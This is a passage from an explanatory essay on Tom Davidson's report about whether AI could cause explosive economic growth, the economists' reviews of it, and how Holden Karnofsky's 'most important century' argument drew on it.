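Growth could keep accelerating without full automation if the automated fraction of tasks kept rising toward 100% and technology kept improving. For example, machines might take over half the remaining tasks one year, two thirds the next and three quarters the year after, bringing the total to 50%, 83% and 96%, with some tasks always left to humans. If a fixed set of essential tasks could never be automated, they would eventually become a bottleneck, though growth might still be very high for a time before that.

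The same model applies to research. As machines take over research tasks, researchers concentrate on the remaining ones, so effective research effort grows even if the number of researchers does not. If automation raises effective effort by 2% a year and φ is −2, technology improves by about 0.7% a year without any population growth. Automation could therefore offset some of the slowdown that semi-endogenous models predict as populations stop growing.

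Davidson gave this model the most weight of those he examined when judging how advanced AI would have to be for explosive growth. He concluded that it would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology. But the model leaves out how economies come to automate tasks, and it assumes that people who lose their work move smoothly to the remaining tasks. It also can't represent new kinds of work well, because adding a task can only reduce output.

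### If ideas keep getting harder to find

Davidson argued that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns to research, which the models already include through φ. Output can fund more AI researchers, so research effort can grow at an ever faster rate. He was answering the objection that growth ten times faster might be out of reach if steady progress already requires ever more researchers.

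This reply is persuasive if machines take over both production and research. But if the American estimate of φ is right, it fails when machines take over only research.

Another version of the objection is that growth stopped accelerating because research became more difficult, and that the change in family size was a coincidence. Restoring the link between output and labour might then achieve little. Davidson tested this idea by putting the modern estimate of φ into models of the preindustrial economy. In Kremer's model, income stays at subsistence level, so population rises in proportion to output. The condition for acceleration is again λ/(1−α) > 1−φ, but α is now labour's exponent and 1−α is land's. If φ is −2.1, growth accelerates as long as land's exponent is below about 0.32. Kremer considered one third a high estimate, based on the share of the harvest that tenant farmers paid to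 landowners. At one third the condition narrowly fails, but with a somewhat lower exponent, growth would have accelerated even if ideas had been as hard to find as they are now.

If population grows at a constant rate regardless of output, these models give constant growth for any φ below 1. Changing φ from 0.5 to −2 makes that growth slower, but only the link between output and population determines whether it accelerates. Davidson therefore thought the demographic transition was probably the main cause of the change, but accepted that it was reasonable to be unsure. The test depends on the same family of models that predicts explosive growth. It cannot show that those models would be accurate in an economy with AI workers, since no modern economy has had a labour force that grows with its output.

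### If the equations lead to infinity

Some of these models imply infinite output within a finite time, which is impossible. The economist Robert Solow mocked predictions that a quantity would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Implying infinite output might make the models seem unfit to forecast anything.

Davidson replied that scientific theories often work only within a certain range. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light but describe everyday motion very well. An economy that turns output into machines and better technology would eventually run into physical limits, and the equations would then stop applying, but this does not mean that it has already reached those limits.

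He also pointed out that in some models of explosive growth, output never becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues call a growth explosion "Type I" if the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite by a particular date. Automating only production gives a Type I explosion, and automating both production and research gives a Type II. Even if technology reached a physical maximum, an economy with fully automated production could keep growing at a rate of sA − δ for as long as it had the resources to build machines. This rate could be very high if A were high enough.

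Trammell added that constant exponential growth also cannot continue forever, and presumably neither can constant output. Economists still use such models because they can be accurate for a limited period. In his view, the purpose of distinguishing types of explosion is to show which developments in AI should make growth accelerate, and roughly how dramatically.

These replies show that the infinity is not a good enough reason to reject the models. The models could still become inaccurate before growth reaches 30%, depending on how far away the physical limits are. In the earlier example of automated production, output is about 80,000 times its starting level when capital growth reaches 30%, an increase that would take almost four centuries at 3% a year. An economy that accelerated this slowly could reach its physical limits before growth became explosive. If AI raised A quickly, growth could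 reach 30% while the economy was still much smaller.

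## What did the economists who reviewed the report object to?

Open Philanthropy published nine reviews alongside Davidson's report. Five reviewers read the final version: the economists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Ege Erdil. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts.

The two most sceptical reviewers were Benjamin Jones and Vollrath. Jones, of Northwestern University, had developed the model of individual tasks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. He thought 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a number. Asked how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task, Vollrath said about 0% for output and about 20% for productivity. Davidson's answer to nearly the same question was 60%. Replacing it with Vollrath's 0% would lower Davidson's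 overall probability of explosive growth by 2100 from nearly 30% to about 1%.

### Is another tenfold rise plausible?

Davidson had argued that because growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise should not be ruled out. Jones agreed that growth had accelerated sharply, because if incomes had grown as fast before 1870 as they have since, earlier generations would have been too poor to survive.

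He objected to measuring the acceleration as a ratio. If growth was once 0.3%, the rise to 3% was tenfold. But if it was once 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite, so the same reasoning would make future growth of 300% or more plausible. Measured in percentage points, the rise was about 3 whichever early figure is right, and a further rise of 27 points, to 30%, has no precedent.

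Davidson accepted that the ratio depends on uncertain ancient data and said he would rely on it less. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained for several doublings of GWP, which would stop anyone from choosing an arbitrarily low starting rate. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, after growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One thinks another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that only a rise of another 0.3 percentage points has any precedent, and that an economy doubling every 25 years sounds absurd. The first economist turned out to be right. The example shows that Jones's rule would have failed once, not that tenfold rises are a regular pattern, and Davidson offered it only as a reply to people who dismiss 30% growth out of hand.

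Jones also thought people underestimate what 30% growth means. He calculated that it would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years, though exact compounding gives about 700. American income per person is now roughly 100 times the minimum needed to survive, so 25 years of such growth would far exceed all the income gains in history. Davidson answered that this comparison understates past progress, because much early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of raising incomes. Jones conceded the point and also said that much depends on how long the growth lasts. A century of it would multiply incomes by 250 billion, but he found a decade more plausible.

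Two other reviewers warned against extending historical curves. Vollrath gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, when she actually weighed a little over 100. Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, used the size of living things as his example. Organisms stayed single-celled for billions of years and then grew larger and larger until the dinosaurs. If that trend had continued, there would now be animals tall enough to touch the Moon.

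Vollrath thought the report should start from steady growth and explain what might end it. Davidson said he had meant to present steady and accelerating growth as two competing starting points, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer. He also accepted Korinek's suggestion that perhaps neither pattern would continue, and added a warning that all the growth models could be missing something important.

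### A more general condition for accelerating growth

Korinek also influenced how Davidson stated his central claim. The draft had focused on whether an economy could use output to produce more labour. Korinek recommended asking which inputs matter for production, which of them people can accumulate, and whether those inputs together have decreasing, constant or increasing returns. Under this framing, AI workers are only one possible route to faster growth. Capital could instead become more important and labour less so, and no one would have to decide whether an AI system counts as a worker. Davidson liked this framing and rewrote the report in terms of increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

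Davidson asked whether models of accelerating growth could help predict when transformative AI would arrive, given that they apply only once something like it exists. Korinek agreed that they could not. He thought economic data could give advance notice only if technology had been getting steadily better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of this. In his view, growth models were most useful for identifying what to watch, which is whether the economy is moving towards increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate.

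### Replacing old equipment and old jobs

Doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require enormous amounts of new equipment. Jones pointed out that the move from horses to aeroplanes replaced stables and coach drivers with airports, supply chains and pilots. A technology 1,000 times more productive than an aeroplane, perhaps an underground railway that crossed the United States in a minute, would require an even larger change in far less time.

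Aeroplane owners and pilots would also have reason to resist. Governments already struggle to manage the loss of jobs and businesses at ordinary growth rates. Most of the world's people live in countries that do not fully use existing technology, which Jones blamed largely on poor governance.

Davidson replied that incomes could rise a lot without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income is about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, GWP per person would rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at a growth rate of about 30% a year.

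Jones thought this was a different argument from the one in the report. Growth models that include AI describe the most advanced economies, but Davidson was now describing poorer people catching up. To explain how they would catch up, Davidson would have to say how AI could overcome corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly. He noted that highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries there. But those salaries are high partly because skilled people are scarce there, so they probably overstate what an unlimited supply of skilled AI workers would add.

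Davidson's other example was expert services. AI systems with the abilities of the most capable people could study medicine, law, teaching or engineering from material already online, and developers could then run as many copies as they needed. Where the law required a human professional, AI might do most of the work for a person to approve. AI could also guide plumbers or factory workers in real time, and later control robots directly.

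Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist this. Davidson agreed that they could significantly delay explosive growth, but not that they could prevent it permanently. If one region allowed AI and robots to run its economy, other regions would probably copy it, or its output would eventually make up most of GWP. In the report, Davidson added that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, and that some biological populations grow even faster. However, a fast-growing business can draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, while the world economy would have to produce everything it needed.

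### Bottlenecks

Jones's main objection was that the things an economy does badly limit its growth. He based this on economist William Baumol's "cost disease". People spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, as they did with food after farming was mechanised, so industries that improve slowly make up more of the economy.

Agriculture once accounted for about half of American GDP and now accounts for only a couple of percent, so even large improvements in farming barely affect growth. In 2018, for example, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

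AI would avoid this problem if it could do everything, but Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster, and adding more of them might only cause congestion. Large gains would require inventing a new way to travel. Research has bottlenecks too, because scientists have to run experiments to choose between the many theories that fit any set of facts. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

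Davidson had discussed several of these points in the report. He agreed that bottlenecks probably explain why past automation did not raise growth, and gave the example of making a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese but a person still has to put them together, faster machines will not produce more sandwiches. But workplaces might be able to reorganise production to do without the human step. The economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, and none has yet permanently stopped productivity growth.

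He also thought growth could be very fast before a bottleneck took effect. If AI could provide everything except care from a human, carers would eventually receive most of what people spend. Until then, they would be a small part of the economy, and the rest could grow explosively.

In their later exchange, Jones and Davidson tried to estimate how much growth this would allow. Jones calculated that if AI did half the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson's answer was that it would quadruple. If tasks worth a share s of the economy become infinitely productive while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, output rises by a factor of

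(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, which he understood to be standard. Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 in this formula.

| Elasticity | Output if half the economy becomes infinitely productive | Years of 30% growth needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 2.6 |
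| 0.67 | 4 times | 5.3 |

If all the workers displaced by AI moved to the remaining tasks, and those tasks needed only labour, each increase would be twice as large. Davidson's fourfold rise would become eightfold, enough for about eight years of 30% growth. When estimating his probabilities, he counted growth as explosive only if it lasted more than ten years, which requires output to rise about fourteenfold. Automating half the economy is therefore not enough, even on his own figures. With an elasticity of two thirds and no movement of workers, reaching fourteenfold would require AI to automate about 73% of the economy.

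Davidson's case therefore depends on AI continuing to take over new kinds of work. He suggested that once people had all the AI services they wanted, AI systems could develop treatments that greatly extend life or design robots for construction. This is possible, but it assumes that research has no serious bottleneck. Faster AI scientists could design experiments sooner but would still have to wait for the results.

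### If people choose leisure

Vollrath accepted more of the argument about research than Jones did, calling the use of AI in research the best reason to expect explosive growth. If the number of AI researchers grew by 20% a year, compared with 2% for human researchers, productivity growth should rise about tenfold even if ideas kept getting harder to find. If technology grows a third as fast as research effort, as Charles Jones estimated, productivity would then grow about 7% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require research effort to increase by 90% a year.

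But higher productivity does not necessarily raise output. As countries have become richer, people have chosen to work fewer hours. If productivity rose by 30% a year and only a third of the gain reached wages, someone who started work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much by 35. Vollrath thought this person could then retire, work 15 hours a week, or take every other year off. If people cut back on work and investment as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow.

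But the inputs to production would have to fall by about 23% every year to cancel out 30% annual productivity growth. A 40-hour week would drop below 11 hours after five years and below three hours after ten. Leisure could offset only a short burst of growth, because people would soon have almost no work left to give up.

Davidson pointed out that if AI and robots did the work, people could stop working without reducing output. Vollrath agreed that this would probably be true eventually, and the disagreement moved to what people would want to buy. He thought they might then choose to own less capital, because a family can use only so many robot servants.

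### If people spend more on what improves slowly

Vollrath's argument about demand resembles Jones's argument about bottlenecks, but it starts with consumers, who generally want a mixture of goods. Refrigerators have become much cheaper, and families have spent the savings on holidays, surgery and classes rather than on more refrigerators. Productivity growth for the whole economy is an average weighted by spending, so as spending shifts this way, it moves towards the rate of the products that improve most slowly.

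Vollrath imagined two products, with productivity growing by 50% a year for A and 10% for B. Suppose people initially spend half their money on each, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and prices fall as productivity rises. The price of A relative to B then falls by about 27% a year, and the ratio of spending on A to spending on B is proportional to the square root of that relative price.

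| Year | Share of spending on A | Productivity growth for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 17% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |

Overall growth falls towards 10%, even though neither product is improving more slowly than before. If A's productivity doubles every year and B's never improves, growth falls further, from 50% to about 3% within ten years.

In the first example, productivity still rises about sevenfold in the first decade, so the argument doesn't rule out a very large increase in living standards. The final growth rate depends on the product that improves most slowly. Vollrath accepted that if AI could improve every product by at least 20% a year, growth would not fall below 20%. New products could also keep growth high for a time by attracting spending.

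He doubted that AI could improve everything, because customers sometimes don't want an improvement. For example, he did not want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok's line that "the growth rate in heaven is zero", and predicted that businesses would even advertise the inefficiency of traditional, handmade goods.

Davidson argued in the report that a preference for human workers was unlikely to stop explosive growth by itself. People differ, and a group without this preference could grow explosively and come to dominate GWP. Countries are also unlikely to let their spending on weapons and natural resources fall towards zero just because machines can provide them cheaply, because they would lose power. Vollrath agreed that military competition was an exception when Davidson raised it with him.

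### How much more could people consume?

Davidson also asked whether demand could limit growth while so many people were poor. Average world income was about a sixth of American income, so raising everyone to the American level would increase GWP about sixfold. Vollrath considered this a good counter-argument, because billions of people still lack goods that people in richer countries take for granted. But at 30% growth, a sixfold rise takes less than seven years, and Vollrath noted that everyone would soon be rich enough for his argument to apply.

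Davidson then pointed to the very rich, whose incomes are 10 to 1,000 times the American average. Vollrath estimated that Jeff Bezos had about 60,000 times as much wealth as he did, but was sure Bezos did not have 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He guessed that Bezos, who reinvests most of his income, spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn.

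To show why this matters, Vollrath imagined 99 ordinary people, who each consume one ordinary unit of goods, and Jeff Bezos, who consumes 10,000 luxury units. An ordinary unit takes one unit of inputs to make, and a luxury unit takes two. If everyone consumed what Bezos does, output would rise from 10,099 units to a million, but productivity, or output per unit of input, would fall slightly, from just over one half to one half.

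This example is a better argument against explosive productivity than against explosive output. Output rises about 99-fold because the economy uses about 100 times as many inputs. People could not supply that much extra work, but AI workers might, unless customers insisted on human labour. Vollrath believed many would, because mass-producing a bespoke suit defeats its purpose.

He was sure that productivity would reach a maximum somewhere, but was open to it being 100 or 1,000 times today's level. At 30% growth, an economy would take about 18 years to grow 100-fold and 26 years to grow 1,000-fold. His estimate of 0% therefore requires demand to slow growth well before productivity reaches its maximum.

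Vollrath made his largest concession when Davidson asked about robots that could build more robots. He thought people would soon have enough of them if they could only act as butlers, but he could imagine people building them without limit if they could do medical research, because he would always want more health. This leaves at least one route to sustained growth that a lack of demand would not block, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero.

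Gaggl, the most favourable of the three economists who read the final version, also expected people to run out of things to want, but only after a long period of explosive growth. He found Davidson's assessment reasonable. He thought AI might replace people in finding ideas even if making physical goods still required people, and he saw no clear reason why growth could not then exceed 30%.

Gaggl used the $4 billion by which Bill Gates's net worth had grown in a year as a rough upper limit on consumption. The world average of about $23,000 would reach this level after 46 years of 30% growth, compared with more than 600 years at 2%. After that, people might want more variety instead of more output, and innovation could continue without GWP growing. Davidson replied that better technology might sustain growth for longer. The $4 billion was an increase in Gates's wealth, not his spending, so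 people might reach their limit much sooner. But even a limit a hundred times lower would leave room for almost 30 years of explosive growth.

### If GDP does not measure what grows

One of Korinek's central scenarios was that AI would take off while GDP stagnated. GDP counts final goods, which people either consume or use as equipment for later production. A new server farm counts as investment, but most of what an AI system would use, such as electricity and maintenance, is an intermediate good and does not add to GDP separately. If AI systems drove up the price of energy, people's real incomes might even fall.

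Korinek compared this to two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one island sell oil to the AI systems on the other, where technology becomes twice as good every year. The humans receive remarkable services in exchange, but these are only a small part of what they consume, and energy becomes more expensive. Human GDP grows modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year. For example, if AI services remained 3% of human spending and their price halved every year, they would add only about two percentage points to human growth.

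Jones and Vollrath doubted that AI would transform the economy as much as Davidson thought possible. Korinek worried that AI might transform it that much without the change appearing in GDP. Forecasts based on gross world product (GWP) would then miss the change. This includes Cotra's forecast, which defined transformative AI by its effect on GWP growth. GDP would capture more of the change if AI systems kept building server farms that national accounts recorded as investment.

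In his correspondence with Jones, Davidson credited Korinek with highlighting this possibility in his review, and said he wanted to distinguish more clearly between human GDP and AI GDP. He thought AI GDP could plausibly grow at 30% for longer, because it could include what AI systems and robots consume. Counting that consumption would also weaken the arguments about demand, which assume that only people consume, but it would make explosive growth a less reliable sign that human lives were improving.

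### Were the reviews negative?

The reviews were the subject of an online dispute in 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, held a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. Karnofsky had written that his "most important century" hypothesis survived the review process and that he now believed it more strongly. One commenter objected that two of the three economists who read the final version of Davidson's report, Jones and Vollrath, had made "strong negative assessments". The commenter asked why these had not changed the funders' minds, arguing that without an explanation, experts would have little reason to enter the contest.

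Davidson replied that he had published a response to each review. He agreed that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but he thought the commenter had made the reviews sound too negative. Jones had called the report balanced and "admirably clear". Davidson found this reassuring because it suggested that he had not missed a major consideration and that he understood why the experts disagreed with him. Another participant thought the criticisms were weak, partly because Jones had appealed to his own intuitions and admitted he might be wrong.

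Jones praised the quality of the analysis, which is compatible with rejecting its conclusion. The commenter was therefore right about the probability of explosive growth, which is what matters most to a funder. But the reviews are weak evidence of what economists in general believe, because there were few reviewers and the three economists who read the final version disagreed widely.

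## What did Karnofsky's most-important-century argument take from the report?

Economists reviewed the claim about growth in Davidson's report. Karnofsky used that claim as one step in a much larger argument that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He published the argument in the summer of 2021, soon after the report, as a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. In a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that people were making very big decisions because of something hardly anyone was paying attention to, and that he could not point to one place where anyone had written down the reasoning.

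Karnofsky claimed little originality for the essays. In a summary on Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credited years of conversations and the work of Open Philanthropy's researchers, especially Cotra and Davidson. Davidson had thanked Karnofsky for prompting the report. The link between the two works is well documented, but they came from the same small group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

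### The steps of the argument

In the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky used "most important" to mean that during this century people would develop technologies that end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events. Whatever replaces them would then create stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. The people alive now would have the last chance to influence how this happens.

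The argument has four main steps, and only the first rests mainly on growth economics:

| Step | Main support | Karnofsky's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do research would make progress and growth explode | Davidson's report and Roodman's model | No separate figure |
| Developers build such AI by 2100 | Cotra's biological anchors | About 2/3 |
| Humans soon stop being the main force in world events | Essays on digital people and misaligned AI | At least 1/2, if the AI arrives |
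| Their successors can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy | Essays on space settlement and "lock-in" | At least 1/2, if humans lose that role |

The three probabilities multiply to about 17%, which is a minimum because two of them are lower bounds. This fits Karnofsky's overall estimate of 15–30% in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (August 2021). One reader objected that an AI revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution might be only one of several before any galactic civilisation, which could change the estimate by a factor of ten.

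This calculation gives no separate probability for Davidson's main question, whether AI that could replace workers would make growth explode. Karnofsky's 2/3 was for "transformative" AI, meaning AI advanced enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, so it must already allow for the chance that bottlenecks prevent the transformation. Davidson's central estimate for explosive growth by 2100 was only about 30%.

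Karnofsky's dates also came from outside the report. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He called Cotra's biological anchors, which compare AI's computing power with the brain's, the main factor in these forecasts. By Karnofsky's account, no AI model as of 2021 had been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performed, but developers would be able to afford much larger models within decades. This comparison doesn't depend on growth economics. AI might therefore arrive on schedule but change the world less than Karnofsky expected, because Davidson's economics were wrong. The economics might also be right but apply to a later century, if Cotra's dates were wrong.

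Davidson's report did not discuss settling the galaxy either. Karnofsky imagined spacecraft that mine materials, build robots and computers, and establish settlements powered by the stars. Some of the inhabitants might be "digital people", detailed computer simulations of human minds. Their virtual surroundings could reset automatically whenever society began to change in an unwanted way, for example if a particular religion stopped being dominant. The designers could fix a society's values this way for billions of years, which Karnofsky called lock-in. He later conceded that he could have done more to explain how AI would lead to lock-in.

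Karnofsky also had his own argument that growth cannot continue as it is. 80,000 Hours illustrated this in *This could be the most important century*, a summary that lists Davidson's report as further reading. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as today's. Karnofsky accepted that present growth could give way to stagnation or collapse, so he needed the growth models to show that an explosion was a realistic third possibility.

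### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator* (July 2021), Karnofsky introduced the growth models with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes identical copies of people. He asked what would happen to the economy if anyone could copy themselves, at some cost per copy. Some of the benefit would come from copying people whose time is scarce. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing technique CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies of her could become physicists or computer scientists.

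The larger effect comes from the feedback loop in Davidson's report. In Karnofsky's illustration, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles food production, raising it to eight units, which support eight people. Each of those eight people has an idea that multiplies production by only 1.5, but together their ideas raise it from 8 units to 205.

Karnofsky reused Davidson's comparison of growth before, during and after the break in the loop, with few changes. He replaced Davidson's AI robots with the Duplicator and left out the column on whether labour is accumulable. He also reprinted a chart from the report contrasting steady with accelerating growth, and cited the report as the detailed defence of his claim that the full loop makes growth accelerate.

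A footnote gives a numerical example. A hundred people produce 100 units a year, every 10 units are enough to create one more copy of a person, and five new ideas raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population and each adds another 1%, output grows by 15.5% in the first year and by 33% in the ninth.

This example assumes every idea is as valuable as the last, so it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Davidson discussed at length and Karnofsky mentioned in another footnote. The omission affects how fast growth accelerates more than whether it does, because the copies can work in both production and research, and in most of Davidson's models growth then accelerates even as ideas get harder to find.

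Karnofsky made a much stronger claim about speed, writing that with a Duplicator the economy could double every year or even every month before it reached physical limits. Doubling every year is 100% growth, more than three times Davidson's threshold, and doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". This is compatible with Karnofsky's argument, because Davidson allowed for the chance that suitable AI never arrives, while Karnofsky assumed that the Duplicator exists and described what could follow. But Davidson's probabilities don't directly support the growth rates Karnofsky described, because they cover only the chance of growth passing 30% a year. The obstacles that Davidson's reviewers raised, such as replacing equipment and waiting for experiments, would be harder to overcome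 at 100%, and harder still if the economy doubled every month.

### From copied people to PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky then replaced the Duplicator with AI. He coined the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything humans do to speed up science and technology. He preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" because he thought something narrower could be enough.

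PASTA might develop gradually, as separate systems learned to write papers, look for errors, design factories and manage other systems. Once it existed, it could copy itself and run at different speeds. Karnofsky thought the AI of 2021 could not drive the loop because it couldn't do everything needed to produce new ideas and get itself copied more cheaply, so innovation still depended on the number of human minds.

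The move from the Duplicator to PASTA changed the argument in two ways. PASTA by definition only has to do research, whereas a copied person can do any job. The loop also became shorter. Davidson's version includes the output that pays for more AI systems, but Karnofsky went directly from ideas to more PASTA systems, explaining that some of the ideas would be about making more and better ones.

Better algorithms could multiply the number of AI systems without any growth in the wider economy. Increasing it further requires building chips and power stations, which the shorter loop leaves out. Benjamin Jones expected much of the delay to come from this construction.

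One reader of the series complained that the definition of PASTA does not specify how much faster science has to become. Automating research could speed it up slightly or a thousandfold. The automation could also happen gradually, with science going from 90% to 99% automated over many years of ordinary growth. Scientists of the past might say that machines already do most of the work, since computers now handle so much calculation, simulation and illustration.

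Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science progress faster than it ever has. He admitted this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven, and said the series gave the main intuitions for it, including the feedback loop.

The same reader thought "transformative AI" was just as vague, even with the Industrial Revolution as the standard. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so someone could argue that ordinary software has already met this standard. Transformation might also happen without fast growth, if AI slowly took over while the economy grew by 1% a year for 150 years. Karnofsky agreed that the term was too vague for forecasters who need questions with clear answers, but he still thought it described something important. Because the term is vague, nobody could say with certainty whether his two-thirds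 forecast had come true, whereas economic statistics would show whether growth had passed Davidson's 30%.

### Does steady growth make transformative AI improbable?

Many people at first found Karnofsky's forecasts too wild to believe, as he once had. In his essay on the burden of proof, he tried to turn this reaction into arguments he could test. One is that if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and few of them can be the most important. Karnofsky answered that a galactic civilisation can begin only once, and probably fairly early in a very long future. This raised the starting probability for a given century to about 1 in 1,000, which he acknowledged was still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion.

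Karnofsky used Davidson's report to answer a different argument, based on the steady growth of the last two centuries. According to this argument, if AI were about to transform everything, it should already be creating enough new products and companies to speed up the American economy. Karnofsky considered this reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. For later dates, he replied that growth had mostly accelerated over thousands of years, so the steady period might be a "blip" that would end when technology restored the feedback loop. He cited Davidson's conclusion that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

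Davidson had tested the idea of a temporary pause by comparing this one with earlier interruptions:

| Period without acceleration | How many times larger the economy became |
|---|---|
| 200 BCE to 1000 CE | 1.7 |
| 1200 to 1400 | No growth |
| 1970 to 2020, whole world | 5.4 |
| About 1900 to 2020, leading economies | 10 to 15 |

The current pause is shorter in years than the first one, but the economy has grown far more during it. Davidson took this as weak evidence that the pause had a systematic cause and was not just bad luck. He also did not treat recovery from the earlier pauses as strong evidence that growth would accelerate again. Karnofsky's "blip" argument is therefore persuasive only if smaller families caused the pause and AI can make up for them.

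Davidson also gave weight to the lack of early signs of explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus had devised seven tests of whether information technology was moving the United States towards such growth, using measures such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. With data up to 2014, five tests showed no such movement, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of 2050–2100. He and Karnofsky therefore drew much the same lesson, that steady growth makes an early transformation less likely but hardly affects the odds of a late one.

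Karnofsky used the report's economic analysis only to argue that forecasts of transformative AI do not need extraordinary evidence, which is close to the question Davidson set out to answer. He used other methods for the forecasts themselves.

### The dispute over ancient growth

In his reply, Karnofsky assumes that growth accelerated over a very long period, but figures for the world economy before about 1500 are extremely uncertain. Ben Garfinkel, who had reviewed an early draft of Davidson's report, thought growth might have been low and roughly constant for thousands of years and then risen in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900. He also doubted that new ideas were the main source of growth before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted a curve to population estimates up to 1700, he could not rule out a constant growth rate, though he considered the data too poor for this to be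 strong evidence. Some of the growth after 1500 came from a one-off event, the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

A calculation from the online debate about Garfinkel's analysis shows that the case for accelerating growth before 1700 depends on a few uncertain figures. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it 13,000 times larger. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. If the economy only doubled between 0 and 1700, the same calculation gives roughly a sixtyfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible and requires no acceleration.

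Davidson distinguished between how bad data affects a model's forecasts and how it affects the model's credibility. When Roodman moved every figure to the top or bottom of its plausible range, his median date for explosive growth changed by less than five years. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, so any curve of this type will predict further acceleration. But if growth was constant between 5000 BCE and 1600, the theory that more people steadily produced faster growth loses much of its historical support.

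Roodman's model also does badly on the period before farming. When he fitted it to data going back a million years, it gave civilisation a 98% chance of eventual collapse. Davidson thought this was a weak objection, because the feedback loop could barely operate when people had no language for sharing ideas easily and had not settled in one place, where they could accumulate much equipment.

Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions avoids some of these problems because it requires only rankings of their early populations and later technology, not estimates of ancient output. The two rankings match perfectly, which supports one part of the feedback loop, the claim that more people produce more ideas. But five regions are a small sample, and the rankings could match even if growth rose in sudden steps. Davidson listed the comparison among the arguments that needed further research.

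In 2000, Robin Hanson instead described history as a series of growth modes, such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own constant rate. If the next change resembled the earlier ones, he wrote, the world economy could within a century be doubling every two weeks or less. Even a "slow" new mode, in which the economy doubled every two years, would make it a million times larger in 40 years.

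In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky used Hanson's work to consider how much of his argument would hold if growth had not accelerated smoothly. He thought the data were ambiguous but fit the accelerating pattern reasonably well. If better data ruled out that pattern, he expected his conclusions to survive with somewhat weaker support.

Some parts of his argument would suffer more than others. Models in which machines do all the work predict explosive growth regardless of what happened in the ancient world, so the theoretical case would lose only a piece of supporting evidence. The answer to the steady-growth objection would also hold, because growth would still have risen sharply in the past. Anyone who ruled out another rise would have to explain why, and Davidson noted that people in 1600 probably could not have imagined the industrial processes that caused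 the last one.

If growth rises in irregular steps, that would most weaken the forecast of when growth will explode, because past steps show that another is possible but give almost no information about its date. Hanson had only two or three past steps to work from, and Davidson saw little reason to expect such steps to follow a regular pattern. Karnofsky himself called Hanson's projection only a best guess.

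### How complete does automation have to be?

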